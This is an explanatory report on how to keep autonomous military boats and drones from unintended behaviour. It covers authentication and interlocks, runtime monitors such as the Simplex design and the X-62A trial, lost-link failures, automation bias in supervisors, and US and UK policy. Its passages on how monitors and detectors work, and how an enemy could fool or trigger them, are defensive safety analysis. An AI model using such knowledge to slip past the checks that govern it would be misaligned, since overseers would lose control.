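The boat first has to check that the order is genuine, which engineers call authentication. The operator's station uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, then sends both. The boat repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the codes differ. This blocks forged and corrupted orders. An enemy could still record a genuine order and resend it, so each message also needs a serial number that the boat accepts only once. An expiry time lets the boat reject orders that arrive too late.

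Authentication doesn't stop a genuine sender's mistake. The message that released the drone boat's lock in June 2025 came from an operator taking part in the test, so it would presumably have passed an authentication check.

A genuine order can also be out of date. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes how one led to the loss of a $10.3 million MQ-9A Reaper drone in May 2017. A Reaper stores an emergency route, which it flies by itself if it loses contact with its crew. Just after a second crew took over this Reaper for landing, their pilot tried to send it a new emergency route. His screen briefly showed that the route was transmitting, but the drone never received it.

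Another Reaper on the ground, transmitting at high power, then drowned out the drone's signals. The landing crew cut their own link, as the procedure required, and the drone flew the first crew's route, the last it had received. That route went far back into the mission area before returning to the airfield, and for the first stretch it kept the transmitters the landing crew relied on switched off. The drone ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost its signals. The manufacturer found no malfunction in the data logs.

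A check against the drone's current state could have prevented this. Software could have compared the fuel on board with the fuel the route needed, and the pilot's screen could have shown which route the drone had stored. A similar check might have warned the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that, in automatic mode, making the launchers ready would fire one of them. But these checks cover only the conditions a programmer thought to include.

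The patrol boat's gun should also have an interlock, which might keep it locked until the boat is inside its patrol area and somebody on the quay has turned a key. The two conditions should be independent, because if a single radio message can satisfy both, they provide only one barrier. The physical button that the Navy's drone boats got after the June accident is an example of an independent condition.

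Limits on area, time and the number of attacks cap the harm even if every earlier barrier has failed, and they don't require the software to interpret the order correctly. An area limit depends on the boat having an accurate position, and an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation. A time limit is a good second barrier because it needs only a clock. At 15 metres a second, a boat that must stop after ten minutes can travel at most 9 kilometres, however wrong its navigation is. Requiring a person to renew permission after each attack would stop a boat with a faulty target recogniser from attacking one fishing vessel after another.

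### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another barrier is a program that compares pictures from the boat's camera with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. It might measure how far a picture is from the training pictures, or run several recognisers on it and check whether their results differ. The program can miss an unfamiliar picture or raise a false alarm over a familiar one.

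False alarms can easily outnumber real ones, because most pictures are familiar. Suppose the boat checks one picture a second for ten hours (36,000 pictures), and one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. The table compares two settings of an invented detector.

| Setting | Unfamiliar pictures caught | Unfamiliar pictures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 90%, false alarms on 1%) | 32 | 4 | 360 | 8% |
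| Cautious about alarms (catches 60%, false alarms on 0.1%) | 22 | 14 | 36 | 38% |

The sensitive setting raises an alarm every minute and a half on average, although the alarms would come in clusters because consecutive pictures look alike. The crew would soon switch the detector off if each alarm stopped the boat, but they could probably tolerate alarms that only locked the gun for a few seconds.

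Even a good detector will miss a decoy that looks like the training images. An enemy who learns what triggers the detector could also set it off on purpose to keep the gun locked.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor checks whether an autonomous boat is about to break a physical limit, such as a minimum distance from a pier, not whether an order or image is unusual. The learned controller steers unless the boat is about to break a limit, in which case the monitor switches to a simple backup, which might just brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this design, the Simplex architecture, as a way to use a main controller that engineers can't fully verify. They concentrate on checking the monitor, the switch and the backup instead.

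The monitor has to act well before the limit, because the boat can't stop instantly. Suppose the patrol boat is heading for a pier at *v* = 15 metres a second, takes *t* = 1 second to start braking, and then slows by *a* = 3 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 15 × 1 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 metres

At 30 metres from the pier, the boat is still within its limits, but the backup can no longer prevent a collision. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible states, in which the system meets all its limits, and recoverable states, from which the backup can keep it within them. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the boat is still in a recoverable state, with some margin. If it checks every half second, the boat can travel 7.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch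 at 60 metres.

The result also depends on the boat's speed and how quickly it can slow down. At 30 metres a second the stopping distance is 180 metres, more than three times as long. If the boat is travelling at the original speed but a heavier load means it slows by only 2 metres a second every second, it will hit the pier at almost 9 metres a second when the monitor switches at 52.5 metres.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. In the traditional design they never do, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This is safe, but a brief hazard may end the mission. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the learned controller resumes control once the system is safe and stable. The patrol boat should be well over 60 metres from the pier before this happens, or it could repeatedly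 speed towards the pier and brake. Phan and colleagues also retrain the learned controller during operation to correct the behaviour that triggered the switch. In a weapon this would be a problem, because nobody would have tested the retrained controller.

Even the backup can be hard to verify if it has to do more than brake. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace proving beforehand that the backup is safe. For example, the system can keep a safe escape path in memory and let the main controller act only if a new safe path will exist afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the stored path. In their simulations, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

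### A flight trial on the X-62A

The best public trial of a monitor on a large military aircraft took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed theirs on the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for testing autonomy software. It doesn't switch abruptly but blends the pilot's command with that of a backup, which makes a level 180-degree turn:

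command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The program continually simulates the backup turn from the jet's current position and finds the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the way. It sets the backup's share of control to λ = exp(−β*h*), where β is a number the engineers tune. If β is 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup 5 per cent of the control, a margin of 0.5 gives it 61 per cent, and a margin of zero gives it full control.

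Over five flights, the team ran 14 tests in which a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one, he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. In others, he repeatedly banked towards a geofence, a virtual boundary. The jet stayed within its altitude limits and never crossed the geofence.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but in several the g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the jet's response was more complex than their model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing. Giving the backup more control would reduce this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. Their safety guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Singletary runs a company that sells this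 kind of technology.

The trial is good evidence that a monitor can stop a determined pilot from breaking a few clearly defined limits on a real jet. However, even if the tests had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent. The trial is weaker evidence about learned software, because a human was flying. In an earlier simulation of the same aircraft, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in the pilot's place, and the monitor also kept the aircraft within limits.

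Another team planned flight tests of a neural network that would fly one aircraft in formation with another, with a monitor to prevent collisions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) says that in some tests a scripted controller would replace the network. This is sensible, because a well-behaved network might never trigger the monitor. The plan also required daylight, rehearsal of every flight in simulation, and a safety pilot ready to take over, none of which is guaranteed for a drone in combat.

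### When the measurements are wrong

A monitor can protect a system only if its measurements are correct. Edwards Air Force Base's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* describes a large surveillance drone with four navigation units. Two were switched off shortly after take-off, as usual. One of the remaining two began producing false data, and the drone did not detect the error, rolled almost upside down and dived. With two units, software can detect a disagreement but can't tell from that alone which unit is right, while a third unit would let it go with the majority.

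Adding copies of a learned component is less useful, since they may all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. If the patrol boat's learned controller uses a camera to see the pier, its monitor could use radar. Radar won't help with target recognition, though, because no simple measurement can distinguish an enemy speedboat from a fishing boat.

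### No safe state suits every case

When the radio link fails, nobody can correct the order, and the system has to respond on its own. Each of the usual responses is safe in some situations and dangerous in others.

| Response to a lost link | When it works | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, hover or circle | The interruption is short, and the water or airspace is empty. | A boat blocks a shipping channel, or a drone circles until it runs out of fuel. |
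| Return to base | The route is current and passes only friendly forces. | An enemy follows the drone home. |
| Continue the mission | The drone is unarmed, or its task can't hurt anyone. | An armed drone kills people after commanders have called off the attack. |
| Land or sink | The area is empty and friendly forces can reach it. | The drone comes down on people, or an enemy recovers it. |

Even a wrecked drone can do harm if an enemy recovers it. After a US Navy surveillance drone crashed in the Middle East, TWZ noted that it could be a significant intelligence loss if an enemy recovered largely intact systems.

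A drone may not carry out the response chosen for a lost link. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from Maryland. FlightGlobal reports that it was programmed to return to base but instead flew towards Washington and entered restricted airspace. A Navy admiral blamed a "software logic flaw", according to The Register (2010), and the operators regained control by switching to another ground station. Regaining control took about 30 minutes, IEEE Spectrum reports.

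In January 2017 the Army lost a Shadow drone during training in Arizona. The drone normally has a range of 77 miles, but a hiker found it ten days later in a tree in Colorado, about 600 miles away (Fortune, 2017). The Army didn't explain what happened, though one newspaper speculated that the drone's emergency system had failed.

A partly broken link can also lead to a crash. In August 2021 the workstation controlling another RQ-4B froze over North Dakota, and the drone had to fly home on a programmed route. It did not descend as planned and crashed in a field. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* says that it did not descend because the pilot had failed to cut the remaining ground connection in time.

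None of these accounts mentions a learned component. Ordinary lost-link procedures can fail too, so they need as much testing as the mission itself, including cases where only half the link fails or the stored route is old.

A better design varies the response to a lost link by place and time. In open water, the patrol boat might wait for two minutes and then go to a meeting point away from its base, but in a shipping channel it might leave the channel before stopping. If the gun locked whenever the link dropped, an enemy could disarm the boat by jamming it, which is why armed forces facing heavy jamming want weapons that carry on without a link. The safer compromise is probably to let a weapon continue only against a target that a person selected before the link failed, and only for a short time.

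### Can a human supervisor help?

If the link works, a person can watch the boat and stop it, but they have to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. After more than 35 years of work on the Patriot missile system, Hawley came to doubt that people can do this reliably.

After the shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says that long periods of watching are tiring and that people who only watch lose touch with what the system is doing. They are slow to notice when something unusual happens and need time to work out what is going on. If they are also poorly trained, he thinks the result is a "de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

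The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. He recommends training on difficult cases instead of drills, so that crews learn when to trust the machine. He also accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm a crew that tried to approve every step. His paper is mostly a personal account, so it is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails.

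Experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had up to ten seconds to view each picture, then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If that applies to soldiers, a short introductory course could make them trust a system more than they should.

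Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets were also more willing to change their answer if the adviser had been extensively tested, as a good supervisor should be.

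Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. Each cadet did five easier trials, and about four in nine of these came with AI advice, or roughly 524 trials in total. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they apparently include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at first and kept that answer may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

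The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, did much better than the public in the practice round and took the survey three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a problem without advice or an alarm, which is the hard part of watching a drone boat for hours.

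A second supervisor doesn't always help. Air Force Times describes a Predator drone crash that began when a particular series of operator selections triggered a software bug and froze the controls. The pilot expected the instructor beside him to take charge, but the instructor thought he was supposed to not intervene.

People disagree about whether to improve the supervisors or the machines. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks come from how people use and over-rely on military AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, counters that brittle and opaque software is a design problem, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* supports part of each view, since it found that a poor interface contributes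 to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

For unusual commands, ARI's argument seems stronger. Better training would not have given the towboat captain in June 2025 a way to stop the drone. Speed is another constraint that training can't remove. According to an article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, the pace of machine-speed systems will probably cancel out any advantage of human judgement. That is persuasive for missile defence, but less so for a patrol boat that could wait 20 seconds for an answer.

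### Many units with the same software

A supervisor's delay matters more when a fault affects a whole fleet. A rough estimate of the possible harm is

wrong attacks = attacks per hour × hours before someone stops them × number of units

Suppose an update makes the recogniser mistake fishing boats for enemy speedboats, and each patrol boat can attack three times an hour. If it takes half an hour to stop the patrol boats, about as long as the Navy needed to regain control of the Fire Scout, each makes an average of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 wrong attacks, and a fleet of forty makes 60. Cutting the delay to five minutes reduces the fleet's total to 10, while limiting each boat to one attack without new permission reduces it only to 40. A single limit for the whole fleet would prevent more wrong attacks than a limit per boat, but the boats would have to communicate to keep count.

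This is an upper estimate because it assumes that every boat meets the conditions that trigger the fault and has a target within reach. That is plausible after a faulty update or an order sent to the whole fleet, but a fault triggered only by an unusual sea state in one bay would affect far fewer boats. For drones with no radio link, the delay lasts until they run out of fuel or weapons, so only limits set before launch can help.

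A safeguard that all 40 boats share can also fail on all of them at once. If an update makes the detector of unfamiliar inputs too sensitive, the whole fleet may stop, much as the drone boats did in the exercise of May 2025. Using different software on half the fleet would reduce this risk, but the Navy would then have two programs to test and maintain. A cheaper precaution is to install each update on two boats and wait a few days before updating the rest. Operators could also send an unusual order to one boat and watch what it does before sending the order to the other 39.

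## What should policymakers require?

The number of these safeguards a programme adopts depends partly on what its government requires before the system enters service. In the United States, the main rule is still the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons but sets conditions for testing and approving them. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one.

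### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive requires tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give "sufficient confidence" that they work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get input from the operator.

The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" but doesn't explain how. It doesn't mention unusual commands either, though its rules on later changes come close to covering them. After the initial operational tests, which try a weapon in realistic conditions, teams have to test any further change and look for new operating states. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can require extra tests of each new state. A change to the table of how the system moves between states may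 require retesting the whole system. On a drone boat, a new way of unlocking autonomy mode would probably count as such a change.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials check that operators can understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

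These reviews would not have caught many of the best-documented mishaps. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it did not apply to the drone boats of 2025. It also exempts some supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment, not people. A Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles seems to fit that description, and one shot down an F/A-18 in that mode in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to pass the tests. Armed forces' decades of experience with such defences are an argument for the exemption, but that experience includes some of the worst unintended engagements on record.

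The directive's wording is also vague. It requires "rigorous" testing and "sufficient" confidence but gives no figures. It makes one official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" without setting any. A single threshold for all weapons would make little sense, so policymakers could require each programme to state its own acceptable failure rate, and the conditions it applies to, before testing starts. Otherwise a team can decide that its results are sufficient after seeing them.

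Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. No text of the update is public, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it will.

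The memorandum's definition of robustness, maintaining "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions", is a promising starting point. The 2023 directive is narrower because it requires AI to be robust "according to design requirements". Suppose a drone boat's requirements cover waves of up to two metres. A developer could meet the 2023 standard without testing the boat in three-metre waves, but under the memorandum's definition it would need some acceptable level of performance in them.

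The memorandum doesn't specify that level. Policymakers could require that a boat outside its intended conditions may abandon its mission, but must still obey a stop command and stay within its hard limits on speed, area and use of force. This is more realistic than requiring it to complete its mission in all conditions, which would be hopeless because no team can test them all. Testers could check the more limited requirement by exceeding the design conditions, one at a time and then in combination.

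So far this is only a definition. It will affect weapons if the Pentagon writes it into the directive or into contracts. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, for publication "where appropriate", so the most useful details may stay classified.

### The pressure for speed

The same memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo applying that idea to counter-drone systems, which detect and bring down hostile drones. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement. The memo bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". If tests indicate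 a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval.

According to ExecutiveGov, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Any refusal requires a signed explanation, and a request unanswered for 30 days goes to Hegseth's front office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a version dated 5 November has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

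Counting delay as a risk is right in principle, because a base without a defence is also in danger. But an official who refuses approval must explain why in writing, while the published summaries mention no similar record for an approval. An official unsure about a system therefore has an incentive to approve it. The Pentagon says the memo doesn't authorise any compromise on safety. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, but these are strong candidates for automatic fire because small drones can arrive quickly and in large numbers.

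Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating a full command requires legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as shaky. The planners say that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has.

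Pentagon planners want the military to buy systems based on their results. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale," they wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is better than judging drones on paper, but competitions mostly test ordinary missions. A drone can win one even if it fails half the time on a command that nobody sent during the competition. If that command is first sent in combat, people may die before anyone learns of the fault.

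### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The services run most tests themselves, so the cut doesn't prove that testing has worsened. But the office approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports the results to Congress independently of the service that wants the weapon. Directive 3000.09 also makes it responsible for standards for testing changes and collecting data after fielding. A drone programme that updates its software every month creates much more of that work than a missile that stays the same for years.

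The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) also found that Navy policy doesn't ensure that organisations representing the sailors who will use a ship consistently take part in planning its tests. The Navy disagreed with GAO's recommendation to fix this. The audit covered shipbuilding generally, but the problem matters for drone boats too, because the people who launch and tow the boats are the most likely to know what happens to the boats outside the planned mission.

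The Navy also had no clear plan to replace its self-defence test ship, an old destroyer that it steers remotely while testing defences against incoming missiles. The ship allows live tests at close range, and the Navy uses the results to check its simulations. Without the ship, the Navy would rely more on simulations and have less evidence that they are accurate. The Navy partly agreed with a recommendation to decide the ship's future, and fully agreed to plan its investment in digital testing tools. Individual programmes now mostly build their own.

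### Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

The military has a serious case for speed. War is "changing faster than the process to support it", Hegseth said in a speech quoted in Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*. A counter-drone gun that is still under review can't protect anyone. Safety restrictions can also take a weapon out of use, as the rule imposed on Patriot crews after the F/A-18 shootdown more or less did.

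Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the threat. Suppose a three-month review would lower the chance that a counter-drone gun shoots down a friendly helicopter with four people aboard from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The review would save 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 lives on average. At a base under regular attack, where the gun would save one life a month, the delay would lead to three more deaths, so the commander should take the gun now. At a quiet base at home, where the gun would save one life every 50 years, it would lead to only 3/600 = 0.005 more deaths on average, so the review is clearly worthwhile.

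These figures are invented, but they suggest that the two bases should have different approval rules. The counter-drone memo's title refers to protecting American airspace, which the military shares with airliners. An interim approval could suit a domestic base if it limits the gun to a small area, requires an operator to approve each shot, and expires automatically.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable for rewriting the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks to American troops and allies if the new version cut testing or limited human judgement. He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident to turn allies against hosting US forces (Office of Senator Gallego,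 2026). If the military loses the use of a base because of one bad shot, counting only deaths will understate the harm.

Better testing can also save time. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which test repeatedly as they develop a product. It concluded that using these practices more could speed up weapons buying, and made 13 recommendations. This is the most promising answer to the argument about speed, because faults are usually cheaper to fix when engineers find them early. But some tests need the finished weapon and time at sea, so some conflict between testing and speed will remain.

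### Is a retrained model a material change?

The counter-drone memo bars a repeat safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Finding new risks is one of the main purposes of a safety review, so under this rule someone has to judge whether a change creates one before examining it. The word "configuration" in the memo may help, because if it includes the version of a learned component, a retrained model is a new configuration and the bar doesn't apply. If it means only the hardware and settings, a retrained model could behave quite differently and still be covered by the old approval.

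Under a separate test in Directive 3000.09, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The table applies the directive to hypothetical changes to an armed patrol boat, and is an interpretation, not official guidance.

| Change | New senior review? | New tests? |
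|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the recogniser on winter pictures of the same enemy speedboats. | Probably not | Yes, to check that safety features still work |
| They train it to attack jet skis as well. | Probably, because the boat has new targets | Yes |
| They add a "pursue" command that lets the boat leave its patrol area. | Probably, if the approval assumed a fixed area | Yes, of the new operating state and perhaps the whole boat |
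| The Navy moves the boat from open sea to a busy strait. | Probably, if the approval covered only open sea | Probably, once monitoring identifies the change |

The first row is the most debatable, because retraining can change behaviour that the engineers meant to leave alone. But the directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram weapons quickly, which would be difficult if three senior officials had to review every retraining. It makes sense to require new tests each time and reserve senior review for larger changes. One weakness is that the service that owns the weapon first judges whether it needs senior review. A Pentagon working group can advise on that decision, but only when asked.

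Policymakers could treat certain changes as material until the developer shows otherwise. These would include any retraining of a component that steers or selects targets, any new command, and any change in what an existing command does. The developer could make its case by comparing the old and new versions side by side, including on commands outside the trained range. For a steering controller, much of this testing could run overnight in a simulator. In a war, an enemy's new jamming may make last month's software useless, so the rule would need an emergency route, such as installing the update on a few boats with tight limits on where they operate and on their use of force.

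The government also has to know when a system has changed. The June memorandum says contracts or other means must prevent companies from materially modifying military AI without the government's knowledge and approval, but it doesn't define a material modification. Separate Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. A similar record for every learned component in a weapon would make it easy to check whether a boat still has the same components it had when it passed its tests.

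*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests going further and treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A new version of the software would then clearly be a change to a weapon, even if the drone carrying it looked the same.

Contracts can also widen a system's use without changing its software. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. A lawful use may still be untested, so the military needs its own written limits on operating conditions.

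### Weapons law, British policy and the Geneva talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to publish their reviews. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

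Legal weapons reviews depend on good testing, because lawyers must know how a weapon behaves to judge whether it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. They serve a different purpose from safety reviews. The law of war doesn't prohibit shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake, so even a careful legal review could approve a weapon that is dangerous to its own side. An unarmed boat that might run over a swimmer may never get a weapons review.

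The UK, which is bound by Article 36, also has a policy on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies from planning through to use and retirement, and senior officers in each major part of the ministry are responsible for putting it into practice. Because it isn't limited to weapons, it would cover learned software in an unarmed drone boat, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But JSP 936 is an internal policy that the ministry can change, and it wouldn't cover a boat whose failure came entirely from ordinary code. A rule based on what a machine can do without a person steering it would cover both boats.

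In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the UN's convention on conventional weapons decided to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding text. For unintended behaviour, the instrument's content may matter as much as its legal form. The text agreed in September leaves out predictability and reliability. A binding treaty with the same omission would do less to prevent these failures than a voluntary instrument with specific testing standards that states actually follow. A binding text would, however, be harder to abandon when testing becomes inconvenient.

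### Reporting mishaps as aviation does

Civil aviation learns from its accidents largely because other airlines and manufacturers can read about them. International rules require an investigation after a serious accident to prevent the next one, not to assign blame, and investigators normally publish their final report. In the United States, pilots and controllers can also use a confidential system run by NASA to report mistakes that harmed nobody.

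The US military investigates its accidents too, often thoroughly. Its safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, which helps people speak honestly but keeps much of what the investigators learn out of public view. The services also rank mishaps mainly by injuries and the cost of damage. After the Reaper was lost in 2017, the military published a summary of the cause. The drone boats that idled in May 2025 caused no reported injuries, and the public learned of the incident only from a newspaper. A cheap drone that fails to follow an order but lands safely may produce no report at all, even though the same fault could be dangerous in an armed drone.

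Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy that airlines don't. An enemy could use a detailed public report to learn which command makes a drone fail. Policymakers could therefore require two reports. Cleared developers and testers across the services would get the full sequence of commands, the system's mode and the software version. The public would get the type of failure, the harm and the number of hours or missions the fleet had completed, which outsiders need to work out a failure rate.

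Reporting also depends on someone monitoring the system in service. KJZZ reports that in the GAO's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are a small sample. But the division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, so the projects may get little help.

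### Eight questions for a developer

Officials can ask for evidence about the version of the system that the military will receive without understanding neural networks.

1. What does each command do in each mode? The developer should have a full table of commands and operating states, including commands from other machines and those the system stores for later. The official can pick a few entries and ask to see them on the real system.

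2. Which commands could cause harm, and when? A hazard analysis should cover each command in turn, with the circumstances that make it dangerous and the safeguard against it. It should include launching, towing, loading and repair, and people who do those jobs should have helped to write it.

3. What were the learned components trained on, and what happens outside that range? Useful evidence includes the range of commands and conditions in training, along with separate results for extreme values, unfamiliar combinations and different training runs. An overall average isn't enough.

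4. What happened when testers sent commands late, twice, in contradiction or not at all? The developer should provide logs of every run, including the failures, and state how many runs there were. Some of the commands should come from independent testers who didn't tell the developer about them in advance.

5. If the main software is wrong, what stops it? A demonstration is better than a diagram here. Testers can give the software a deliberate fault, load the vehicle to its maximum weight, and see whether the interlocks and the runtime monitor still keep it within its limits. They should repeat the test with a failed sensor.

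6. Who can stop the system, and how long does it take? The answer should come from timed trials with ordinary crews, including people nearby such as a towboat captain. If the radio link may fail, the developer also has to show how far the system can go, and how many attacks it can make, before it stops by itself.

7. What has changed since the last approved version? The developer should provide a list of software versions and training data, a comparison of old and new behaviour, and the name of the person who decided whether the change was material. Engineers should also have practised going back to the previous version.

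8. What has gone wrong so far? The developer should hand over a complete record of mishaps and near misses, with the hours of use and the commands that came before each one. The contract should give military investigators access to the raw logs, so that they don't have to rely on the developer's explanation of the next failure.
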